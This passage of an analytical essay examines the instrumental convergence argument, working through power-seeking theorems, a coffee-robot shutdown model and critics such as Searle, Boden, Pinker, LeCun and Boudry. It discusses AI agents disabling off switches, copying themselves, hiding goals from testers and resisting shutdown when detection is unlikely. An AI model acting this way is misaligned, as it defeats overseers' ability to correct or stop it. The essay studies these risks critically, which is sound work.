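**The robot has a model of the interference.** *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the search space in which its designers defined it, so the program could never look for ways to win beyond the board. This is true of ordinary chess engines, but Omohundro's robot has a goal about games in the physical world and can predict what unplugging would do. Coding agents are also less confined than chess engines, since their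 commands run on real computers. The agent in Chen and colleagues' experiment that tried to gain administrator rights was treating a restriction on its work as something it could change.

**The robot has a way to resist shutdown.** A robot that can't reach its off switch can't disable it, even if it wants to. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on how to design agents that people can reliably turn off, lists other methods a capable agent might use, such as making threats or promises, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to its power supply.

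**No constraint outweighs the gain.** A constraint might be a penalty, a rule that removes the option, or something else the robot values.

**The goal reaches far enough ahead.** The robot must still have something to lose when the interference comes.

None of the numbers stands for a feeling. We could add a feeling by supposing that the robot dreads being switched off. The dread would affect the robot's choice only by changing how the options compare, perhaps by adding 0.3 to the value of staying on. Feelings may be what makes outcomes matter to people. If so, a machine without feelings would need something else to fix its ranking, such as an explicit program, a prompt or a disposition produced by training. The derivation assumes that something fixes the ranking, but it doesn't show that any existing system ranks its options as consistently as it requires.

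### From one decision to accumulated power

The coffee robot decides only once, and comparing two numbers is enough to give it an incentive to disable its off switch. The argument for this incentive therefore requires neither functional persistence nor felt ambition. Persistence matters for what comes next, because disabling the switch gives the robot very little power.

Suppose each attempt an agent makes to remove a restriction has an independent 30% chance of success. An agent that gives up after one failure succeeds 30% of the time, while one that is willing to try ten times succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Persistence helps much less if failure attracts attention. If each failed attempt carries a 50% chance that someone notices and ends the run, even an agent that never gives up succeeds only about 46% of the time.

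Goal maintenance matters because power takes time to accumulate. An agent that increased its resources by 10% at every step would have about 2.6 times its original resources after ten steps and 117 times after fifty. But if it had a 5% chance of losing track of its goal at each step, it would have only about an 8% chance of keeping that goal through all fifty. Subgoal adoption is also necessary, since an agent might keep to its task without ever adopting the aim of gaining resources, even if they would be very useful.

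A goal can persist even if no single running program does. Bostrom notes that software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and move between machines, so the survival of one copy might matter little to them as long as some later system still had the goal. A series of short-lived agents could therefore accumulate power if each handed its goal and its gains on to the next.

### Theorems about random goals

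The coffee robot has a goal we chose, but the instrumental-convergence argument is about most goals. Several researchers have proved power-seeking theorems to support this broader claim. The best known are by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 studied agents that move between states of a simple environment and collect a reward in each. In their model, an agent's power is its ability to reach valuable states, averaged over many possible reward functions.

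Suppose a robot can end up switched off, in the kitchen, in the office or in the hall, and can reach the three rooms only by staying on. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same range. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the best, so there is a 3/4 chance that the best outcome requires staying on. With 99 rooms, that chance would be 99/100.

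Turner and colleagues don't have to assume that goals are drawn at random. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the top value to being switched off and the other 18 give it to one of the rooms, so three times as many goals favour staying on. The general theorems depend on a symmetry of this kind, in which the options that remain after shutdown match only a part of those that remain otherwise.

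In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that an agent needn't choose the best outcome for this to hold. If the robot picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough, its chance of staying on, averaged over the 24 assignments, is still 3/4. The same is true of a robot that always picks the worst outcome. The result depends on *retargetability*, Turner and Tadepalli's term for the property that changing the values redirects the robot's choice. A robot that ignores the values and always lets people switch it off isn't retargetable, and its chance of staying on is zero.

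The theorems require particular kinds of environment, but they don't require feeling or very good decisions. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of them also assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time, which is a real restriction on its goals. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions and lets a superintelligent agent move resources among them. The agent will drain a region it doesn't care about if the resources are worth more elsewhere. The result is clear, but the model assumes that the agent places no value on what it destroys.

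Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems often prove something other than what the argument for catastrophe needs. The results of Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, neither of which is the same as gaining power over people. Thorstad also objects that the models describe an agent intelligent enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He adds that training may reward a system according to a simple rule and still produce a mind much more complex than that rule.

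### Is the danger in the plans?

Some writers on AI risk think that the danger comes from the task, so the argument needs no assumptions about the agent that carries it out. Zack Davis has claimed that instrumental convergence is a fact about the possible plans and not about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger developed this idea with an example in which someone picks a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some enormously difficult aim, such as a fast working copy of a human brain in software. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone.

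Turner, whose theorems people might cite in support of Bensinger's claim, disagrees with it. He points out that the claim is about most plans that achieve one hard goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. Picking successful plans at random, with a preference for short ones, is also a way of selecting plans. To predict that an AI would choose a dangerous plan, we have to assume that it selects plans in this way or a similar one.

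Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve a task and 990 of them are dangerous. An agent that picks one at random will choose a dangerous plan 99% of the time. An agent that reliably rejects dangerous plans will keep looking until it finds one of the other ten. This may lower its chance of success. If the best safe plan has an 80% chance of success and the best dangerous plan has a 95% chance, choosing the safe plan lowers the chance by 15 percentage points. The world sets the size of this reduction, but agents can differ in whether they accept it.

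Turner's objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out a weaker claim, which he allows might be true. Training that pushes hard enough for success might tend to produce agents that won't accept a lower chance of success, and if safe plans are rare, those agents will often choose dangerous ones. Experiments could provide evidence for or against this prediction about what training does to agents.

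Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, so even a rule for sorting a list of plans counts. The convergence argument therefore assumes something about the agent's psychology, but it needn't assume that the agent feels anything.

### Do random desires favour power?

Gallow tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumes that she is rational and that we know nothing about her desires, so he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He also separates the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it, which Bostrom conflates. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. In the same way, power might be useful to Sia without being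 worth pursuing.

His first results count against convergence. In any one-off choice, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two given options. This is consistent with the toy case, where being switched off is as likely to be better than ending up in the kitchen as it is to be worse. Staying on is more likely to be better only because it leads to three outcomes instead of one.

Gallow finds the same effect in a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, only one of her ten possible plans takes the first prize, so she waits with probability 9/10 if all the plans are equally likely. He concludes that random desires make Sia more likely to choose options that lead to more choices later, and options that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, which has three options, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and about a 29% chance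 of choosing the least predictable.

He also finds support for Bostrom's claim that agents will tend to protect their desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires, after which she would certainly choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever of two outcomes is better by her present standards, rather than being left with a single outcome. When the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same range, she does better to keep her desires two times out of three.

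An agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to survive. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so other things being equal she is more likely to play. He also stresses that an option can become more likely and still be unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

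Both Gallow and Turner and colleagues treat an agent's desires as randomly drawn. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reply to critics of a draft, Gallow accepts that this is the assumption to challenge and asks what distribution they would use instead. One answer is that the distribution should reflect what developers choose to train for. Training could make AI systems safer than random agents, since developers can reward them for accepting shutdown, but it could also strengthen the incentive to avoid shutdown. In the toy case, being switched off is the best outcome for a quarter of random goals, but it is hardly ever the best outcome for an agent halfway through delivering coffee or repairing software.

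### How much power?

The step from seeking some power to taking it away from humanity is much larger than the steps before it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that some things would help agents with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents will pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more is always better for him.

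Bostrom offers a reason to expect an agent to pursue even a limited goal without limit. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made them correctly, and then to check again. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake and each check halves that chance. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. If each check has a drawback that the agent counts as equal to losing 0.1 points, it stops after the third. If checks have no drawback and it has nothing better to do, it never stops. A limited goal therefore guarantees limited behaviour only if continuing has some drawback that the agent takes into account. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence without serious rivals might be able to gain resources with very little effort, because a single self-copying space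 probe could start a chain of expansion. He accepts that an agent without such technology, or one with equally powerful competitors, might not find expansion worthwhile.

The convergence thesis doesn't establish whether AI systems will care enough about other things to hold back, because that depends on their values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, as in one of Russell's examples. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do after many steps of a difficult task, when the harmful step may be less obvious and nobody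 has asked about it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to Svarc, cite tests in which leading models tried to escape oversight or avoid replacement.

They accept that wanting some power doesn't imply wanting enough power to destroy humanity. They suggest that the case for convergence becomes stronger if we assume more about the agent's circumstances. AI systems might face hostile conditions in which people constantly replace them and frustrate their goals. For the coffee robot, such conditions raise the chance of interference. If that chance is 0.5 instead of 0.1, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.50. Disabling it is still worth 0.78 after the penalty of 0.2, so the penalty no longer deters the robot even for a single delivery, whether or not the robot resents its treatment.

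In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The numbers in the coffee robot example define what counts as doing better, but real options are often harder to compare. Tarsney, who defends part of the thesis, proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options. Whether more money or more computing time gives an agent more power might depend on the agent, so we may not be able to predict which one it will choose just from knowing that it will seek power.

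He thinks the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its final goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome could do at least as well as it could from any other position. It would still have to weigh the resources and risk involved in gaining that power, along with anything it valued that the attempt would destroy.

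## What critics mean when they say AI has no desires

The convergence argument applies to an agent only if it ranks its options by a goal that is partly in the future and can work out how being switched off would affect that goal. A critic who says that AI has no desires may or may not be denying that AI meets these conditions. The philosopher John Searle meant that computers aren't conscious. The psychologist Steven Pinker means that nothing in AI's history gave it an urge to dominate. The philosopher Maarten Boudry means that AI's goals don't extend beyond its current task. People who worry about AI often accuse such critics of attacking a strawman, but that accusation is much fairer against some of these claims than others.

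### No consciousness, so no real motive

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books in 2014. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the main passages and responds to them. Searle thought there was no real danger of computers rising up to kill us, because such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He anticipated the objection that a machine only needs to behave in the right way, and agreed that this is enough for flying planes or winning at chess. But he argued that a superintelligence out to destroy us would need real malice, and that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

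Saying that AI has no desires is a reasonable answer to somebody who fears a malicious machine. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Searle describing the fear in much the same terms, as one of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". But Bostrom's imaginary AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay has no malice. It would take resources because they would improve its count. To predict whether it would take them, we need to know how it selects its actions, and Searle had already accepted that an unconscious computer can select good moves in chess.

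Hibbard thinks Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A self-driving car can run someone over whether or not it is conscious. He also describes a machine that, without malice, acts to win approval and finds that it can get more by altering the people who give it. A commenter replying to Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, looked for Searle's positive argument and found a comparison between human thought and a laptop's spell-checker. The spell-checker's lack of motives doesn't show that no program could have them in the sense Bostrom's argument requires.

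Searle argued that a system could copy all our behaviour and still lack a mind. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) says he thinks this argument fails, but to predict the effects of AI he sets it aside and measures intelligence by what a system does. Machines that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. We can treat motivation in the same way, though Chalmers doesn't do so there. He counts disinclination among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion, since a machine able to design a better successor might not be motivated to do it. If motivation is also a matter of what a system tends to do, a machine could still lack it, but we would have to learn this from its conduct or its workings rather than infer it from its lack of consciousness.

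The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden put more weight on caring. Her 2018 essay *Robot says* compared AI systems with John Marcher, the man in a Henry James novella to whom no one has ever really mattered. She wrote that nothing matters to AI systems either. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her conclusion that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, because a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

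Her comparison with Marcher doesn't support her conclusion much. By her own account, he was helpful and dutifully considerate to his friend May Bartram for years, although May never really mattered to him. He presumably had other reasons, and he was at least capable of feeling. Still, anyone who watched him would have predicted his conduct quite well and been wrong about his feelings for May.

Boden also argued from needs. *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, a summary by the Michael Dukakis Institute, reports her point that living creatures seek resources to stay alive, and that hormones and other chemicals serve their particular needs. Machines, she argued, get their goals from people and feel no satisfaction. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig replied that a machine might one day have some form of subjective experience, though he admitted that verifying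 it would be a problem. The convergence argument doesn't depend on which of them is right, because a coffee robot can't deliver coffee without electricity, even though it doesn't need electricity as an animal needs food.

Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a blog post on Boden's essay, poses a dilemma for anyone who traces human motives to how things feel. If the feeling of hunger helps to cause eating, then it is part of the natural world and a machine could in principle have something like it. If it causes nothing, it can't explain why people eat. A defender of Boden could accept the first option and say that no existing machine has such feelings. Feeling would then be one possible cause of persistent action. Showing that it is the only one would take further argument, and the chess engine is already a small counterexample.

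In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, an interview from later in 2018, Boden said that robots "don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do", so they won't turn round and do things we don't want. But she added that in solving the problems we give them they "might come up with solutions which don't suit us", which is close to the worry she was dismissing. A comment under the blog post gives an example. Someone builds an AI to trade stocks on the news faster than rival AIs, and it works out that it could win by shutting down the power grid that supplies them. The AI still has the goal it was given, but it has adopted a subgoal that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

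Inman Harvey (2024) argues that AI research has overwhelmingly produced tools with no agency or motivations of their own, so we may blame any risk entirely on the people who use them, and "the robots could not care less". Even if he is right about who deserves the blame, that would not prevent harm such as a power grid failure.

Searle's and Boden's claims about consciousness and caring are not objections to the convergence argument unless persistence itself requires feeling. Boden also says that machines do what people design them to do. That is a separate claim about how well designers can control what they make, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

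### No inherited urge to dominate

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker accepts that machines can have purposes and credits Norbert Wiener with explaining purpose in terms of feedback and control. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he objects to the assumption that intelligence brings a particular goal with it. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that it is a mistake to confuse a circuit in one primate's brain with the nature of intelligence. In an earlier version, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he writes that a designed intelligence could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue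 themselves for people to eat.

Bostrom would agree with nearly all of this, since his orthogonality thesis is a more general form of Pinker's distinction. The convergence thesis applies only once an agent has some goal. An agent that is good at finding new means to its goal, as an intelligent one is by Pinker's definition, may find that controlling resources is one of them, whether or not it enjoys dominating anyone. Even a shmoo that wanted to feed as many people as possible would have a reason to stay alive until it had bred.

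Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. Animals evolved a survival instinct through natural selection, but AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun and Zador also pointed out that not all intelligent animals seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, although males of both species fight over mates.

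The essay doesn't mention that an AI might protect itself for the sake of some other goal, so it doesn't answer Bostrom or Omohundro. But some people do argue from evolution. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that unless people program advanced AI correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has defended a similar view at length. Denying that AI systems have the relevant kind of evolutionary history directly answers this argument.

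Pinker, unlike LeCun and Zador in their essay, also discusses an AI that does harm without any will to power, such as a system that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would foolishly give it control without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand what its makers meant. In his view, the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, so engineers could not accidentally leave it out of an intelligent system.

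This reply answers the convergence argument, but it is in tension with the distinction Pinker started from. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, then knowing what people want does not imply wanting it too. The dam's controller could understand that its makers would hate to see the town flooded, but whether that knowledge stops it depends on whether their wishes are among the goals it balances. Pinker's point about testing is stronger. Engineers do build things step by step and try them out, and he cites falls of more than 90% in accidental deaths over the twentieth century as evidence that societies learn to make technology safe. That argument is a forecast about designers and institutions and needs no premise about desire, so it would apply just as well to machines that wanted to rule the world.

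He also relied on what AI could do at the time, writing that it had succeeded in tasks that mapped well-defined inputs to outputs, in unchanging environments and without stepwise reasoning. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, but it doesn't fit a coding agent that changes its approach after each failed test.

### The 2019 debate

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Elliot Olds opened it by writing that people who worry about power-seeking think power and survival would help with almost any final goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this directly.

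Stuart Russell then described a toy world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot's best policy is to press the button, and that this requires no hatred or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". He called this a simple mathematical observation, which is correct if pressing the button carries no penalty.

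The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun made five points. Two were about power. He argued that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, and that a machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. The other three were about the robot's goal. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself and you can turn it off. He added that only a fool would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that anyone competent would keep a way to add new terms to the objective later.

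LeCun is right that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and in saying so he concedes Russell's point about the time before the coffee arrives. His point is less reassuring for an agent with an open-ended goal, because that agent's reason to protect itself never ends. LeCun saw this, so he added that open-ended objectives need safeguards.

Zador argued that killing everyone would almost never be the best way for the robot to achieve its goal. He reasoned that killing people is very risky if the robot isn't all-powerful, because they will retaliate. If it is all-powerful, it has endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best plan in the world he had defined, and that changing the assumptions didn't refute this, any more than changing a 2 to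 a 3 refutes 2 + 2 = 4. He added that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things he hopes to avoid.

Both of them had a point. Retaliation is a real deterrent that Russell's toy world leaves out, and if it is severe enough, the robot will leave people alone. But a robot that protects itself with a forcefield is still resisting shutdown, as the argument predicts. Zador had shown that an agent might do this without violence, and a machine that nobody can switch off is dangerous if its goal turns out to be wrong.

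By this stage Russell was accusing the other side of missing the point, since the behaviour he feared didn't depend on built-in emotions. LeCun made the same accusation in return, arguing that simple terms in the objective would prevent that behaviour and that building an AI without them would be like building a car without brakes. He also claimed that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", which is the only claim in the debate that bears directly on how persistence works. If that were wrong, he asked, why don't animals such as orangutans try to dominate others?

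LeCun's claim that instrumental aims are weaker than built-in drives is false for an agent that maximizes expected value. Such an agent gives an instrumental aim exactly as much weight as the share of the final goal that depends on it. If a robot fetching coffee is certain to fail unless it opens a door, opening the door matters as much as the coffee. But animals and trained networks needn't work like this. Hunger moves an animal that has never thought about starving, whereas an instrumental aim moves only an agent that has worked out the connection and still has it in mind. LeCun may therefore be right about some real systems. His example of orangutans is weak evidence, because an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain from ruling others and may never consider it. Instrumental aims can also be strong in people, who will work for decades to get money that most of them want largely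 as a means.

From here on the argument was about designers. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a coffee machine able to kill people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that firms have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, and gave the example of a social media system that selects content to maximize clicks.

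LeCun took this as evidence for his own side. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. His point was that people change the objective when side effects appear. Russell replied that this proved his own case, because Facebook's owners had given a very powerful platform the wrong objective. The history supports both of them. Designers made the mistake that LeCun thought only fools would make, and they were able to correct it because the software had no plan for preserving its objective.

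LeCun eventually listed what he thought everyone could accept: nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives, they must do so when bad effects appear, and there should be an easy way to train small changes by interaction. He suggested that the disagreement was over the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. This states the crux well, but it leaves out why the risk is serious according to the convergence argument. LeCun's main safeguard is the ability to change an agent's objective, and an agent of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom describe would have reason to remove that ability. He needs to show that designers can build agents that accept correction, not just that they would like to.

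LeCun argued that no existing system was of the dangerous kind. He wrote that engineers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, and that it then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it can't spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. This distinction between training and use is a fair objection to Russell's claim that the worry covers any system that optimizes a fixed objective, which Russell took to include nearly all present-day AI. A network that labels photographs, for example, isn't trying to lower its error rate while it labels them. But a language-model agent can get a goal from its prompt after training has ended, and it can devise new strategies for that goal on a real computer. LeCun said in 2019 that nobody had a good design for a system that could do that.

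Bengio said the whole matter came down to whether people can handle the mismatch between an AI's objective and human values. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell would not. He also said that correcting mistakes as they appear gets harder as systems become more powerful, because each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to correct it. LeCun suggested that AI systems could help set the objectives of other AI systems, and Bengio answered that such learned judges tend to be biased.

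Critics can understand the convergence argument and still doubt that it would matter in practice. In the debate, LeCun restated the argument accurately and gave reasons for such doubt. His reasons leave the derivation unchallenged and concern whether the people who build AI can limit its goals, foresee its mistakes and keep the power to change it.

### Goals that don't last

Hendrycks argued that AI development meets the three standard conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some variants do better than others, and successors inherit their features. He inferred that AI would evolve towards selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many obedient, gentle animals, because human breeders decide which dogs reproduce. They think present AI is domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to develop, copy and release.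 AI would "go feral" if it began to copy itself and compete for resources without supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

They acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might breed lethal AI. They also don't claim that market competition always selects for good behaviour, though they note that it helped make flying safer because passengers prefer safer airlines.

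The paper expressly leaves the convergence argument outside its scope, so it can't fairly be accused of misrepresenting that argument. But domestication bears on convergence. Customers want agents that obey and finish the job, so breeders can strengthen functional persistence, as training did for the coding models of Cai and colleagues, while selecting against anything that looks like selfishness.

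Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its true aims. They object that an AI would deceive its makers only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a good objection to an evolutionary account. The convergence argument avoids it, because an AI that cared only about the water behind a dam could have a reason to hide that goal until its makers stopped testing it. That AI needn't be selfish, which for Boudry and Friederich roughly means caring about its own survival for its own sake.

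Boudry has since attacked the convergence argument directly. In his essay for Human Progress, he accurately describes it as needing "no emotions at all—just a thin layer of means–end reasoning". He objects that it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are bundles of drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive, from those of digital systems, which are narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self.

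None of this is a claim about feeling, as Boudry's discussion of deception shows. He writes that a moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing and that its genes have no conscious intentions, yet he calls this deception because the genes' future depends on whether the trick works. He denies that a language model deceives anyone in this sense because, once it is in use, nothing about its future propagation depends on the result. Boudry is asking whether the machine's behaviour has the right causes and effects, whereas Searle asks whether the machine is conscious. The convergence argument does need something like the goal maintenance beyond a single context that Boudry denies, so if he is right about future systems, the argument fails for them even if they turn out to be conscious.

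Boudry's two meanings of "goal" leave out the cases that matter most. Suppose a firm's managers tell an agent to raise revenue and leave it running for a year. This goal isn't of the evolved kind, because the managers can change it and it involves no sense of self or impulse to survive. But it isn't short-sighted either, and it applies in every situation the agent meets that year. Boudry's definition of evolved goals includes an impulse to self-preservation, so showing that AI lacks such goals rules out self-preservation as a basic drive, but not as a means to another goal.

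### Conditional goals and the off switch

Boudry's main example is the chess engine, which doesn't resist being rebooted even when it is about to deliver checkmate. Language models do nothing until someone prompts them. Both are easy cases, because the engine has no model of anything beyond the board and an idle language model has no task that shutdown would interrupt. The test is an agent that learns, halfway through a job, that someone plans to stop it. Boudry reads the reported resistance in such cases as role-play.

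For more capable systems, he proposes writing the limits into the goal. An AI should pursue its target "only while you are running and subject at all times to further instructions", and any resistance to shutdown should set its reward to zero. We can apply these rules to the coffee robot with ten daily deliveries and a 10% daily risk of being switched off for good.

| Rule | Expected total if it leaves the switch alone | Expected total if it disables the switch |
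| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries count only while the robot is running | 5.86 | 9.98 |
| Resistance cancels all reward | 5.86 | −0.02 |
| Resistance cancels all reward, but people notice it only 30% of the time | 5.86 | 6.98 |
| Shutdown earns credit for the deliveries it prevents | 10.00 | 9.98 |

Counting deliveries only while the robot is running changes nothing, since it never makes any while it is off. Requiring the robot to follow further instructions helps if its goal is to do whatever its owner asks, now or later, but if its goal is to finish the present job, it has a reason to avoid hearing new instructions.

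Cancelling the reward works better than the fixed penalties of the previous section because the loss grows with what the robot stands to gain, so the rule would hold for a thousand deliveries as well as for ten. But somebody or something has to recognize the resistance. With ten deliveries at stake, the robot disables the switch if it thinks the chance of anyone noticing is below about 41%. The rule also has to cover forms of resistance that its designers haven't thought of, such as talking the owner out of using the switch.

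The last row of the table is closest to the shutdown indifference that Boudry says every AI should have. The robot loses nothing by being switched off, so it won't spend any time preventing it. But if the credit is too small, the robot may still resist, and if it is too large, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off.

So Boudry's proposal answers the convergence argument on its own terms, and with a suitable rule it removes the incentive. That doesn't mean AI systems will obey such a rule. Designers can write a utility function for an imaginary robot, but developers of language models mostly shape behaviour by training, and a model that has always accepted shutdown in training may have learned something narrower than indifference. Boudry writes that it would obviously be foolish to design an AI that resists reprogramming by its own maker. Like LeCun's point about brakes, this leaves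 open whether designers can reliably get what they intend.

### Is there a single agent to have the goal?

Eric Drexler and Séb Krier, whom Boudry quotes with approval, doubt the more basic assumption that advanced AI will be a single, persistent entity. Drexler, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, points out that developers increasingly combine many specialized models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. He adds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, criticizes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that advanced capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own".

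This is also about function. A collection of models that never shared an objective for longer than one step would not accumulate power, however capable each was. But a goal can outlast the programs that serve it, as a company's policy can outlast the employees who carry it out. The convergence argument depends on whether the combined system keeps steering towards the same result. Drexler's description suggests a way to prevent that, by giving each part a narrow job and letting people inspect what passes between the parts. But developers could also connect the same parts to pursue one aim for months, and customers might pay more for that.

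The AI Futures Project replied to Krier that people inside AI companies talk about the motivations of AI systems because doing so is useful and predictive. It added that if he meant there could be only one AI with one set of goals, its scenario contained many. Boudry thinks this second answer misreads Krier, and he seems to be right. Krier was asking whether any one system is coherent enough to count as an agent, and the number of systems doesn't affect that. The appeal to prediction is a better answer. A system is coherent enough for the argument if attributing a goal to it lets us predict what it will do in new situations, but Krier has a strong case if the attribution works in one setting and fails in the next.

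### Who is misreading whom

The strawman charge fits Searle best. He was reviewing a book whose author warns against reading human motives into machines, and he answered it by denying that machines could have real malice. Boden's essay replies to the popular question of whether robots will take over, so her claim is better described as incomplete. LeCun and Zador's claim is also better described that way, since their essay is mostly about HAL and the Terminator. But they do say that power-hungry robots seem to be what worries people most, and a reader could easily come away thinking that they had dealt with the serious version of the fear.

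Boudry states the convergence argument fairly in one essay but less fairly in another, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. There he describes it as the view that sufficiently intelligent systems might develop self-preservation and a drive for dominance, and says it rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected. His description omits that the argument also requires the system to have a goal.

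Defenders have misdescribed their critics too. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, complains of people who say we can just switch the machines off, as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that. The complaint fits Pinker's remark that Dave disables HAL with a screwdriver, but not Boudry, whose ideal machine could foresee being disabled and have no reason to mind. In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quotes in the debate, Russell said that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun replied that he understood it but thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligence and stupid enough to leave out the safeguards.

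The defenders' vocabulary has made the confusion worse. Russell's robot has no emotions but does have a "desire" for coffee, and in the same interview he said that it will "have self-preservation" and will kill you if you threaten it on the way. He has also compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent relative. Gorillas lost out to a species with evolved ambitions, so a reader could reasonably take the comparison to mean that evolved ambition is the worry.

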